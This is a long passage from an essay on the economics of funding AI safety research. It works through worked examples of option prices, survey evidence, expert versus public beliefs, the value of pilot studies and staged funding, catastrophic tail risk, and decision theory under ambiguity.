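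Telling people that an outcome is uncertain can still change how they value it. In *Stated preferences with survey consequentiality and outcome uncertainty* (2023), some Tanzanian businesses received a version of an electricity supply survey that included uncertainty, which changed how they valued the uncertain part of the service. It is less clear whether people respond to the exact probability. *Waiting or acting now?* reached no firm conclusion on whether support depended on how likely the damage was. If respondents react to the mention of a risk but not to its size, their answers can't show what raising *p* from 10 to 20 percent is worth.

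A funder can't infer someone's estimate of the chance of success only from what they would pay. Suppose a person would pay at most 10 percent of a year's consumption for the safety programme, which costs them 0.111 in utility. They might value success at 0.9, as in the worked example, and give it a 12 percent chance. Or they might accept the stated 20 percent chance and value success at only 0.56. The funder would need to ask for the person's estimate separately to know whether to correct it.

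### What polls about AI leave out

There seems to be no published survey of what people would pay for AI safety research. Jones derives figures from the value of a statistical life and also compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. That is evidence of what a country has given up for safety, but people could see the pandemic happening, and the lost output doesn't show the most they would have paid.

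The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of these, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and 78 percent preferred mandatory safety standards, while 8 percent preferred no regulation. None of the reported questions mentions a price, a tax or a research programme, so the results don't distinguish someone who would pay $5 for an off switch from someone who would pay $5,000.

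The answers also depend on the alternative offered. 57 percent of voters preferred banning data centres to having a local one with no AI-specific rules, but support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative came with safety rules. Because the off switch in the question is "guaranteed", agreeing with it doesn't show what people would pay for research that might fail to produce one. The institute notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an open problem.

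In an Associated Press-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. People can call every goal in a poll important without choosing among them, as they must when they spend limited money.

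Public First came closer to asking about money in a poll of Americans. More respondents thought increasing government funding of AI research was a bad idea than a good one, and the same was true of a new tax on the use of AI models. But many may have taken "AI research" to mean making AI more powerful, so the result doesn't show that they would refuse to pay for safety. A British trial of 3,467 adults, described in the forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, measured willingness to act on different harms from AI, not willingness to pay.

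*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had experts and US voters rate the impact of the same 18 AI risks, and their likelihood from 0 to 100 percent. A survey of willingness to pay could ask about beliefs in the same way and then describe a programme with a stated chance of success and a randomly assigned cost. It should also ask respondents what chance of success they really gave the programme and whether they thought developers would do the work anyway. Seven-point scales like those in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on whether AI is a risk and whether it needs regulation, can't replace these questions because nobody can convert the answers into an amount people would pay.

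### The payer's beliefs or the expert's?

Even a perfect survey would leave the funder with a moral question. The economist Paul Portney posed it in 1992 using an imaginary town called Happyville. The residents believe that a natural substance in their drinking water causes cancer, and each of the 1,000 adults would pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The best experts test the substance and find it harmless. If the residents would together pay more than a treatment plant costs, should the director of environmental protection build one?

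The residents can say that the money and the water are theirs. Removing the substance would also ease their worry, which is a real benefit even if the substance is harmless. A government that overrules them needs to be sure that its experts are right, and on AI the experts disagree. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and notes that some experts are sceptical of research on catastrophic risk and alignment. The people who know a research proposal best may also be the ones applying for money to carry it out.

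The case for using expert probabilities is that people want to be safer, and a false belief about a programme's chance of success doesn't make them safer. Suppose the public gives the safety programme an even chance of success when the best estimate is 1 in 5. People would vote for a bill of 25 percent of a year's consumption, since their option price is 31 percent. Paying it would lower their utility by 0.333, for an expected benefit of 0.18. They would be making a mistake by their own standards, because they care about surviving and have misjudged how much the programme helps. Economists already measure such losses. Schlee and Smith describe how Foster and Just estimated a "cost of ignorance" for consumers who had bought goods while misinformed about their quality.

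Payers can also be unaware of a real danger. If a town's water is poisonous and nobody knows it, the option price of cleaning it is zero, but few people would call the treatment worthless. Beliefs can be manipulated too. Cameron concludes that a group wanting to limit support for climate policy could do so by emphasizing how uncertain the science is. If payers' own beliefs determine the value of safety research, a successful advertising campaign against the research would lower its value, even if everything in the advertisements was false.

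One compromise is to take the trade-off between money and safety from the public and the probabilities from experts. Regulators do something similar when they multiply the value of a statistical life by scientists' estimates of how many deaths a rule will prevent. For the safety programme, this means working out what it would be worth to someone who had the public's preferences but accepted an independent panel's estimate of *p*, the chance of success.

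An option price calculated from a panel's estimate of success is no longer the most that people would agree to pay. If the panel puts the chance of success at 1 in 5 and the public puts it at 1 in 20, a programme costing 12 percent of a year's consumption is worth buying on the panel's estimate, but voters would accept only about 4 percent. The panel's estimate is better for judging whether the programme is worthwhile. The funder still needs the voters' option price to know whether they will support the tax, and a large gap is a reason to explain the evidence to them before imposing it.

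### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Even if everyone affected wants a programme, some of their beliefs may need correcting. Economists call the rule that society should follow such agreement the Pareto principle. But Philippe Mongin, an economist and philosopher, showed that the agreement can be spurious, meaning that people disagree about both facts and values and these differences happen to cancel out.

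If research produced a technique for making AI systems follow instructions more reliably, developers might respond with caution and use it to make existing systems safer before building stronger ones. Or they might respond with speed and use it to release stronger systems sooner. Ann is most afraid of a catastrophe, so caution has a utility of 0.9 for her and speed has a utility of −1.2. Ben is ill and hopes that powerful AI will find a cure, so for him speed has a utility of 0.9 and caution has a utility of −1.2.

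Ann thinks there is an 80 percent chance of caution, so she expects a gain of 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.48. Ben thinks there is an 80 percent chance of speed and also expects a gain of 0.48. Both would gladly help pay for the research. The table shows what they would expect if they agreed on the facts.

| Chance of caution | Ann's expected gain | Ben's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.48 | −0.78 | −0.30 |
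| 50% | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| 20% | −0.78 | 0.48 | −0.30 |

If the two settled on a single probability, whatever it was, at least one of them would want to cancel the programme, and their total expected gain would be negative. They agree on the programme only because at least one of them is wrong about its chance of success.

In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler compared this kind of agreement to a duel that two men agree to fight because each is sure he will win. They proposed that society must follow a unanimous preference only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Under their assumptions, society's values are then a weighted average of individual values, and its probabilities a weighted average of individual probabilities. With equal weights, Ann and Ben's probabilities average to a 50 percent chance of caution, and the programme fails. The theorem doesn't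 determine the weights, so it leaves open how much an expert's opinion should count relative to a taxpayer's.

In 2014 Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler suggested a weaker requirement. A unanimous choice should count if there is at least one probability at which everyone would expect to gain. Ann and Ben's programme fails this test too.

A programme that can only help does better on this test. Suppose Ann values success at 0.36 and gives it an even chance, while Ben values it at 3.6 and gives it a 1 in 20 chance. Each expects a benefit of 0.18, so both agree to pay 12 percent of a year's consumption, which lowers each one's utility by 0.136. Both would still expect to gain if they shared the belief that *p*, the chance of success, was 0.38 or more, so the programme passes. But if *p* is really 0.05, their combined expected benefit is 0.198, which is less than the 0.273 in utility they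 lose by paying. Passing the test shows that some shared belief would justify the agreement, but the funder must still ask whether that belief is reasonable.

### When everyone lives or dies together

There are two ways to add up welfare when the outcome is uncertain. An ex ante planner works out each person's expected utility, using that person's own beliefs, and then combines the results. An ex post planner judges how good each outcome would be for society, and then averages over the outcomes with a single set of probabilities. If everyone has the same beliefs and the planner adds up utilities, the two methods give the same result.

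Whether people share a risk or face it separately can matter if the planner cares about how deaths are distributed. Compare two programmes that each halve a 1 percent risk of death. The first addresses a risk that strikes people separately, as road accidents do, so about 1 percent of a large population will almost certainly die without the programme and about half a percent with it. The second addresses a shared risk, a 1 percent chance that everybody dies. Either programme lowers each person's risk by half a percentage point, so an ex ante planner, who judges programmes by each person's risk beforehand, values them equally.

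An ex post planner might not. One who dislikes inequality could score each outcome by the square of the share of people who survive, which makes it especially bad for a few to die while the rest live. Another might count the loss of everyone as three times as bad as the sum of the deaths, because it also prevents a future. Their gains are:

| How the planner scores an outcome | Halving a separate risk | Halving a shared risk |
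|---|---|---|
| Share of people who survive | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| Square of that share | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |
| Loss of everyone counts three times | 0.0050 | 0.0150 |

A planner who dislikes unequal outcomes would put road safety ahead of AI safety, and one with a special aversion to extinction would do the reverse. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney pointed out in 1980 that a wish to share risks fairly conflicts with a wish to avoid large disasters when the fairest outcome is for everyone to have the same fate.

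The economist Marc Fleurbaey defends the ex post approach partly by arguing that a planner can know more than the people affected. When people face separate risks, nobody knows who will die, but the planner knows almost exactly how many will. The planner has no such advantage when everyone shares the same risk, and Fleurbaey accepts that society should follow unanimous preferences when everyone will end up equally well off in every outcome. This objection therefore does not rule out using the option price for people who share the same beliefs.

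It doesn't settle what to do when beliefs differ. Suppose half the population gives the safety programme a 5 percent chance of success and the other half gives it 35 percent. Their option prices average 14 percent of a year's consumption, so a programme costing 12 percent passes an ex ante test, even though half the population would vote against it. If an ex post planner relies on a panel that puts the chance of success at 10 percent, the option price is about 8 percent and the programme fails.

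When people face separate risks, both halves of the population could be right. A careful driver may know that a new crash barrier will do little for her, and a reckless driver may know that it could save his life, so replacing their beliefs with an average would throw away information. An AI safety programme, by contrast, lowers the risk either for everyone or for nobody. People may reasonably differ over how much they value success, but if they disagree about its probability, *p*, that can't be because their own circumstances differ, so the funder has less reason to leave each person's estimate uncorrected.

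## Does doubt about the probability itself change the value?

A funder may have to combine estimates of success from two experts, or two estimates of their own. Suppose a research programme is developing a new alignment technique that depends on an assumption about how AI systems learn. The programme has a 40 percent chance of success if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. The funder thinks both cases are equally likely, so *p* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.

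The average is 0.2, as in the worked example, but this funder seems to know less than someone who has watched many similar programmes and seen one in five succeed. Under expected utility, both should pay exactly the same if they must decide once and for all, though many people would expect the less certain funder to pay less.

### Only the average counts

A fixed payment costs the same utility whichever case is true. The programme brings an expected 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if the assumption holds and nothing if it doesn't, so the funder can expect

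0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.18

This equals 0.9 × 0.2, so the option price is again 0.153 of a year's consumption. A coin toss followed by a 40 percent chance amounts to a 20 percent chance, and the person paying gains nothing from knowing that it came in two steps.

Working out an option price for each case and averaging them gives too low a value, because the option price rises more and more slowly as *p* increases. The option price is 0.265 if *p* is 0.4 and zero if *p* is 0, which averages to 0.132. Someone who used that average would refuse a programme costing 0.14 of a year's consumption, even though its expected utility gain of 0.18 exceeds the 0.163 lost by paying for it.

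| Belief about *p* | Correct option price | Average of the option prices |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.2 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Anything from 0 to 0.4, equally likely | 0.153 | 0.146 |
| 0 or 0.4, equally likely | 0.153 | 0.132 |
| 0 (80% likely) or 1 (20% likely) | 0.153 | 0.095 |

The last figure in the table is the expected surplus. If *p* can only be 0 or 1, knowing *p* means knowing the outcome, so averaging option prices is a milder version of the mistake of using expected surplus.

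The average can be quite different from a best guess. Someone might put *p* anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, with each doubling in that range equally likely. The median is then 1 in 100, but the average is about 1 in 46 because the high values pull it up. A programme that costs 1 percent of a year's consumption is not worth its cost at 1 in 100 but easily is at 1 in 46.

The funder also has to average the expected fall in risk, not *p* alone. Suppose the baseline risk is either 0.2 or 1.8 percent, with equal chances, and success would halve it. The average baseline is 1 percent and the average *p* is still 0.2. The programme is worth 0.036 in utility if the research can only work in the low-risk case, and 0.324 if it can only work in the high-risk case. The usual 0.18 is correct only when *p* and the baseline risk are unrelated. If AI systems are dangerous for the same reason that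 they are hard to make safe, 0.18 is too high.

All of this requires odds on the different cases. A funder who can't defend even those odds has no average to use, and people who prefer Ellsberg's urn with the known mix of balls don't choose by averaging.

### The best budget isn't the average of the best budgets

Economists who aren't sure of their inputs often run a model many times with different values, find the best policy in each run, and average the policies. Jones's figure of 8.1 percent of GDP is such an average. This method is flawed, as Lemoine and Rudik (2017) explain in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, because the policymaker in each run knows the inputs exactly and only the economist running the model is uncertain. The average therefore describes what governments would do if they learned the truth just before choosing.

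Jones's formula, with the corrected units and a baseline risk of 10 percent, shows that the error can go either way:

| Belief about *p* | Best budgets in the two cases (% of GDP a year) | Their average | Best single budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.4, equally likely | 0 and 5.9 | 2.95 | 0 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 and 15.8 | 7.9 | 8.3 |

A government that expects *p* to be 0.2 gets back only 85 cents on its first dollar, so it should spend nothing. The average budget is above zero because a budget can't fall below zero, however bad the research is.

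Lemoine and Rudik find that the two methods agree only under conditions that rarely hold. Policy must not adapt to what people learn later, except as it would if they had known the truth from the start, and marginal utility must fall linearly as consumption rises. Most standard utility functions, including the one in the worked example, don't meet the second condition. Crost and Traeger (2013) tested the averaging method on a well-known climate model with uncertain damage in *Optimal climate policy*. The method sometimes got the direction of the uncertainty's effect wrong, and it recommended cutting a larger share of emissions while spending less on the cuts.

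The correct method is to calculate average welfare across all the draws for each possible budget, then choose the budget with the highest average. With Jones's ranges and his original units, that budget is between 10 and 11 percent of GDP, not 8.1 percent. With the corrected units it is zero, because the first dollar returns about 49 cents on average. Averaging the best budget for each draw would still give a figure above zero, because spending is worthwhile in some of the draws.

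### What a pilot is worth

The funder's doubt starts to matter once they can learn something before committing the money. Suppose funding the programme reduces utility by 0.2, as much as a person loses by giving up a sixth of a year's consumption. If *p* is either 0 or 0.4, funding it now has an expected value of 0.18 − 0.2 = −0.02, so the funder should turn it down.

Now suppose a small pilot study could show whether the assumption behind the technique is true. The funder would pay for the full programme only after good news, which has an even chance of arriving, so the expected gain is

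0.5 × (0.36 − 0.2) = 0.08

The pilot is worth doing if paying for it reduces utility by less than 0.08. If the pilot and the main programme are paid for out of different years' consumption, that limit is about 7 percent of consumption in the pilot's year. If the funder knew that *p* was exactly 0.2, the pilot would be worthless.

| Utility cost of the programme | Best result without a pilot | Expected result with a pilot | Value of the pilot |
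|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.155 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Information from a pilot is worth most when the choice between funding and not funding the programme is closest, which here happens when the programme costs 0.18. A very cheap programme is worth funding even without a pilot, so the information adds little. A programme costing 0.4 isn't worth funding even after a good pilot result.

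Real pilots can give wrong results. If this one is right 80 percent of the time in either case, a favorable result raises *p* to only 0.32, and the value of the pilot falls from 0.08 to 0.044. If it is right less than about 56 percent of the time, it is worth nothing, because a favorable result would not raise *p* above the 0.222 needed to justify the cost. A pilot that only shows better benchmark scores may also be worth nothing, if the scores would improve just as much when the technique is useless against the real danger.

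A pilot only has to distinguish a more promising case from a less promising one, even though we may never observe whether the programme succeeds.

### Keeping a choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people should be more cautious about a choice they can't undo if they expect to learn more. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) illustrate the argument in *Option Value* with a tract of wild land. A planner can develop it now or later, but development is permanent. Over time, researchers may learn what the land is worth if left wild. A planner who ignores this possibility and relies on today's average estimates will develop too much.

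The gain from keeping the choice open until the information arrives is the quasi-option value. When the choice is between two actions, it is

average of the better action in each case − the better of the two averages

In the research example, the choice is whether to fund. The better option gains 0.16 in the promising case and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.08. Without information, the better option is not to fund, which gains 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 0.08, the same as the value of a perfect pilot. It can't be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the new information.

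Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the idea with a wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, which breeders might use to develop corn that grows back every year. They assume a 25 percent chance that preserving the habitat brings any future benefit, and a 90 percent chance that developing it does. The expected future benefits are $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development. Even so, the quasi-option value is $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop now only if the immediate gains from development exceed those from preservation by at least that much.

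Quasi-option value doesn't depend on disliking risk, unlike the option value that Weisbrod introduced. *Real Options and the WTP/WTA Disparity* (Zhao and Kling, 1998) describes an art buyer whose friend, a dealer, can inspect a painting in two weeks. If the buyer has to decide today, they will offer less than the painting is worth to them on average, because buying today means giving up the dealer's advice.

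A survey that asks what people would pay for safety research now may get low answers even from people who think the research is likely to work, because they may expect to know more next year and prefer to be asked then. If the government will decide only once, their answers understate the option price.

### If the danger arrives first

Waiting for more information is a bad idea if the research would then come too late to help. Zhao and Kling find that impatient buyers will pay more today because waiting is worth less to them. For safety research, the chance that dangerous AI systems arrive during the wait has the same effect as impatience.

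Take a programme with a utility cost of 0.1, which is worth funding at the average *p*. Funding it now gives 0.08, and waiting for a perfect answer about *p* gives 0.13 if the research would still be in time. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of still being in time is above about 62 percent. If dangerous systems have a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, waiting four years for the answer is better than funding now, but waiting five years is worse.

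We can also ask for the largest bill someone would accept for funding the research now, if waiting would bring a free and perfect answer. With *w* as the chance that the research would still be useful after the wait, the utility cost of that bill is

0.18 × (1 − *w*) / (1 − 0.5*w*)

| Chance the research is still useful after waiting | Largest bill for funding now (% of a year's consumption) |
|---|---|
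| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 3.2 |
| 75% | 6.7 |
| 50% | 10.7 |
| 0% | 15.3 |

A person pays nothing today if they can wait at no risk, and the full option price if they have no second chance. Even a 10 percent risk of being too late justifies spending a fifth of that price now.

The table assumes that somebody else finds the answer while the funder waits. Fisher and Hanemann make a similar assumption, that what the planner learns doesn't depend on how they use the land. That suits the corn example, because botanists can study a plant without anyone clearing the forest. Safety research is often different, because nobody will find out whether a technique works until someone funds the research. Waiting then brings no information, so the funder should start with a small grant.

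### Paying in stages

In *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, Roberts and Weitzman (1981) worked out when a funder should start a project they can stop at any time. The funder pays for each stage and learns from it, but benefits only if the project is finished. A funder who must commit to the whole project should start it only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. A funder who can stop partway should also start some projects that fail this test, because they can abandon the bad ones before paying for most of the work.

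To get a simple rule, Roberts and Weitzman assume that beliefs about the final benefit follow a bell curve, and that the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. They measure it by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. The funder should continue as long as the expected benefit is above a cutoff *m*, which solves

remaining cost = average of *Y* when *Y* is above *m*

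*Y* is a random number with an average of zero and the same standard deviation as the benefit. The cutoff falls quickly as the uncertainty grows:

| Standard deviation ÷ remaining cost | Lowest expected benefit worth continuing for, as a multiple of remaining cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.04 |

Starting a project whose expected benefit is negative can be worthwhile if there is enough uncertainty. An oil company might pay for a cheap seismic test at a site where it expects drilling to lose money, because the test could show that drilling would be profitable.

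In the research example, the benefit is equally likely to be 0 or 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.18, which is 0.9 times the cost of 0.2. This puts the cutoff at about 0.083, far below the expected benefit of 0.18. The result is only a rough guide, because a distribution with two equally likely values is not much like a bell curve. The rule also excludes sudden breakthroughs, which Roberts and Weitzman leave to other models.

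A simple two-stage version makes the saving clearer. Suppose the first stage costs 0.04 in utility and reveals which case is true, and the rest costs 0.16 in a later year. A funder who stops after bad news can expect

−0.04 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.16) = 0.06

The same programme was worth −0.02 when the funder had to commit to all of it.

### Programmes that are hard to stop

These gains disappear if the funder never stops anything. After the first stage, the researchers' jobs and those of their colleagues depend on the next grant. The researchers also understand the work better than anyone else, so outsiders may find it hard to tell disappointing results from slow progress. A government that has publicly promised to make AI safe may not want to announce that its main programme isn't working.

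In the two-stage example, the value returns to −0.02 if the funder always continues. The programme breaks even if the funder stops one time in four after bad news, so staged funding can be worthwhile even when the funder often fails to stop. It helps to agree beforehand what result would end the programme, and to have someone outside the team judge it.

If research stops and specialists leave the field, a later funder may need years to assemble another team. That is some reason to keep a small group working through a discouraging period, especially if the danger could arrive soon.

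Other effects of research cannot be undone. For example, nobody can take back a published method that also makes AI systems more capable. If the main doubt is whether a programme will do harm, stopping it later may not prevent that harm, and quasi-option value favours delaying funding until the funder knows more.

### Doubt about the size of a disaster

So far the doubt has concerned *p*, and the worst possible loss has stayed fixed. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what happens when people don't know how bad a disaster could be. He averaged over this doubt using ordinary expected utility, but the result was alarming.

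Suppose losses follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 2. The chance of a loss above 12 is about 1 in a billion. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 1 or 3, it still averages 2, but the chance of a loss above 12 rises to about 1 in 63,000. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the standard deviation is 3. Only the average probability of each outcome matters, as before, but doubt about the standard deviation makes that average much higher for extreme losses.

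Weitzman applies this to future consumption. People learn about the width of the curve from a limited number of past observations, which contain little information about events far worse than any they have seen. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability of a disaster falls relatively slowly as the disaster gets worse. As people approach having nothing, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises faster than the probability falls, so the amount someone would give up today for one sure unit of future consumption becomes infinite. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

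To get a finite answer, he assumes a lowest level of consumption, below which people die, and derives it from the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth 100 years of consumption, the lowest level is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If the figure is 1,000 years, to reflect the loss of a whole civilisation, the lowest level is about 0.1 percent. With the example's utility function, an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much at the first level as it is today, and a million times as much at the second. A 1 in 10,000 chance of falling that far therefore adds 1 unit to the price of a sure future unit at the first level and 100 at the second. The price is now finite, but it depends on the lowest level of consumption, which nobody knows.

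Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on how much people dislike risk. According to Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, other critics have questioned the fat tail, the utility function, or whether the theorem matters for cost-benefit analysis at all. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formal version of them.

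Even if the theorem is right, it doesn't help a funder distinguish good research from bad, because if a catastrophe is infinitely bad, any programme that makes it slightly less likely is infinitely valuable. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" among several possible disasters that might each need this kind of analysis. He thought climate change was the most worrying of them, but called that view perhaps little more than raw intuition.

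### Tiny chances of vast benefits

A similar problem arises when the possible benefit is enormous but finite. Suppose a programme has a 1 in 1 million chance of success and everything else matches the worked example. If we count only the benefit to the person who pays, the programme is worth about 5 cents per person, or roughly $17 million across the United States. If we also count half a million future generations, each the size of the present one and each counted the way Jones counts a single generation, the benefit is about a million times larger. Each person should then give up 47 percent of a year's consumption, or about $26,500, for research that will almost certainly fail.

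Most people would see this as a reason to distrust the calculation. Philosophers often call the willingness to follow it "fanaticism". A budget set this way would go to whoever described the largest possible future, however little evidence they had that they could protect it.

One response is to ignore very small probabilities. Weitzman objects that any cutoff is arbitrary, and that a small, imprecise probability isn't the same as zero. The effect of a cutoff also depends on how the funder divides up the work. A programme with a 1 in 5 chance of success might consist of 1,000 grants that each add 1 in 5,000 to that chance. A funder who ignores anything below 1 in 1,000 would reject every grant, and so the whole programme.

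We could instead limit how good or bad an outcome can be. This stops the stakes from growing forever, but a limit for each person may not be enough. *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* describes cases in which society treats a catastrophe as infinitely bad even though each person's utility has a limit. It proposes a different way of counting welfare when population size can change, which gives catastrophes less weight. A funder who adopts it must take a position on the value of people who may never exist.

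I am more convinced by the practical objection that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to know whether a programme helps or harms. If the chance of success is 1 in 1 million and the chance of an equally large harm is 1.1 in 1 million, the programme is worse than doing nothing. No pilot or panel could detect that difference, and multiplying it by half a million generations makes the possible mistake larger.

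### When only present people count

Most of these problems disappear if the funder counts only people who are already alive. Each person can lose at most the rest of their life, which the worked example values at 180 years of consumption. Removing the 1 percent risk therefore can't be worth more than 1.8 years of consumption per person, so neither an infinite loss nor a vast future can justify unlimited spending. An error in the value of life still changes the benefit, but only proportionally, so halving the value halves the benefit.

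The best budget is also small when the risk is small. In Jones's model, even before the correction to the units, it is zero if the baseline risk is 0.1 percent and only people alive today count.

The limit depends on the catastrophe killing people. The example's utility function has no lower bound, so a disaster that left survivors with almost nothing could count as far worse than death. An analyst who included such outcomes would need Weitzman's minimum level of consumption or something similar, and the answer would again depend heavily on where that minimum was set.

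A cutoff for small probabilities is unnecessary here and could do harm. With *p* at 0.2, the programme lowers each person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. EPA rules typically lower that risk by no more than 1 in 1,000 in a year, so a cutoff high enough to exclude the programme would also exclude most ordinary safety regulation.

The possibility of harm still matters, but the funder is now better able to deal with it. If a programme has a 20 percent chance of helping and reviewers disagree about whether its chance of doing equal harm is 5 or 15 percent, its expected value is positive either way, and they can look for evidence to narrow the range.

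## When is a single probability the wrong tool?

The funder whose programme depended on an assumption about how AI systems learn could average the two cases because they had a probability for each. With no basis for those probabilities, they could either treat the cases as equally likely and still take the average, or assign no probabilities and decide another way. Economists and statisticians have argued about this choice for a century.

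### What Knight thought people couldn't measure

Knight sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six without throwing the die. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a house fire that way, but can count the fires among many similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can't calculate the odds and has too few similar cases to count, so has to rely on an estimate. Knight thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to treat such an estimate as if it had an objective chance of being correct.

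The difference matters in business because counting makes losses predictable. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of its bottles will burst, so it can budget for breakage as it does for wages. Nobody can budget for failed factory extensions in the same way.

Knight accepted that people facing an isolated case act on their estimates anyway, so his argument gives less support for abandoning probabilities than people often assume. Someone who has to bet on the colour of a ball from an urn, knowing only that it contains red and black balls, must act as if the two colours were equally likely. Knight added that few decisions are truly isolated, except when someone's whole fortune or life is at stake. Preventing a catastrophe that could kill everyone looks like such an exception, so a funder who followed Knight would use their estimate of *p* much as an insurer uses a frequency.

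He also noticed that people judge both how likely something is and how far to trust that estimate, and that their actions depend on both judgments. The standard theory of rational choice, developed three decades later, does not represent the second judgment separately.

### Getting a probability out of choices

The statistician Leonard Savage set out that theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). As *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* recounts, he faced sceptical and sometimes hostile statisticians who held to the conventional approach, which bases probability on frequencies. Savage based it on choices instead. His main conditions for a rational person are:

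- For any two actions, they prefer one or are indifferent.
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- If they would prefer A to B after learning that some event had happened, and also after learning that it hadn't, they prefer A to B now.

The last condition is the sure-thing principle. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result.

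Savage proved that anyone who meets these conditions, and a few more technical ones, chooses as if they had given each event a single probability and maximised expected utility. Bets can reveal that probability. Suppose a funder can choose between a bet that pays $100 if the programme succeeds and one that pays $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If the funder prefers the programme bet when the urn has 10 red balls and the urn bet when it has 30, they must switch somewhere in between. If they switch at 20, their *p* is 0.2.

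Nobody could settle that bet for safety research, because nobody can observe whether the programme succeeded. The funder can imagine an infallible referee, but would then be describing a choice they will never face. Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy between a real decision and a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be convincing, or some other argument may be better. Savage meant the theory for "small worlds", in which a person can list all the relevant possibilities beforehand.

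### Choices that fit no probability

The two-urn bets described earlier compare a known mix of balls with an unknown one. Ellsberg had another example that conflicts directly with the sure-thing principle. One urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown mix. A player chooses between A and B, and then between C and D:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
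|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| C | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| D | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose A and D. Choosing A over B implies that red is more likely than black. C and D pay the same if the ball is yellow, so choosing D over C implies that black is more likely than red. No single probability of drawing black fits both choices. In both A and D, the player knows the chance of winning, which is 30 in 90 for A and 60 in 90 for D.

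The same pattern can arise in funding research. Suppose one technique has a 40 percent chance of success if the assumption about how AI systems learn is true, and no chance if it is false. A second technique has a 40 percent chance if the assumption is false, and none if it is true. Each costs 0.15 in utility, paid in different years. The expected benefit of either technique alone is between 0 and 0.36, depending on how likely the assumption is to be true. Together they have a 40 percent chance of success whether or not the assumption is true, so funding both has an expected benefit of 0.36 and costs 0.30.

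A cautious funder might want both techniques but refuse either one alone. No single probability is consistent with this choice, because under any one probability the pair's expected gain is the sum of the two separate expected gains, and a positive sum requires at least one of them to be positive. The choice is still sensible because buying both protects the funder against being wrong about how AI systems learn.

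Ellsberg described such behaviour as deliberate and orderly. He reported that some people, including Savage, kept to their choices even after seeing that these broke the axioms. But later experiments make the preference look less like a settled principle. In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) found that people avoided vague bets when comparing them with clear ones, but the aversion seemed to disappear when they judged a vague bet by itself. A voter might therefore mark down an AI safety programme when it appears next to a road-safety programme with well-known results, but not when it appears alone. It would be odd for the value of the research to depend on whether a survey shows another programme beside it.

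### Declining to rank

In *Knightian Decision Theory*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, the economist Truman Bewley dropped a different part of Savage's theory, the requirement that a person can always rank two actions. In his model, a person has a set of probabilities and prefers one action to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability in the set.

Suppose a funder can only narrow *p* to between 5 and 35 percent. A programme costing 1 percent of a year's consumption is worth funding at any value in that range, so the funder prefers to go ahead. A programme costing 12 percent is worth funding at 35 percent but not at 5, so the funder has no preference either way.

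This is different from being indifferent. If the funder were indifferent at a cost of 12 percent, any small discount would persuade them to fund the programme. But at a cost of 11 percent, the programme is still worth funding at some values of *p* and not at others.

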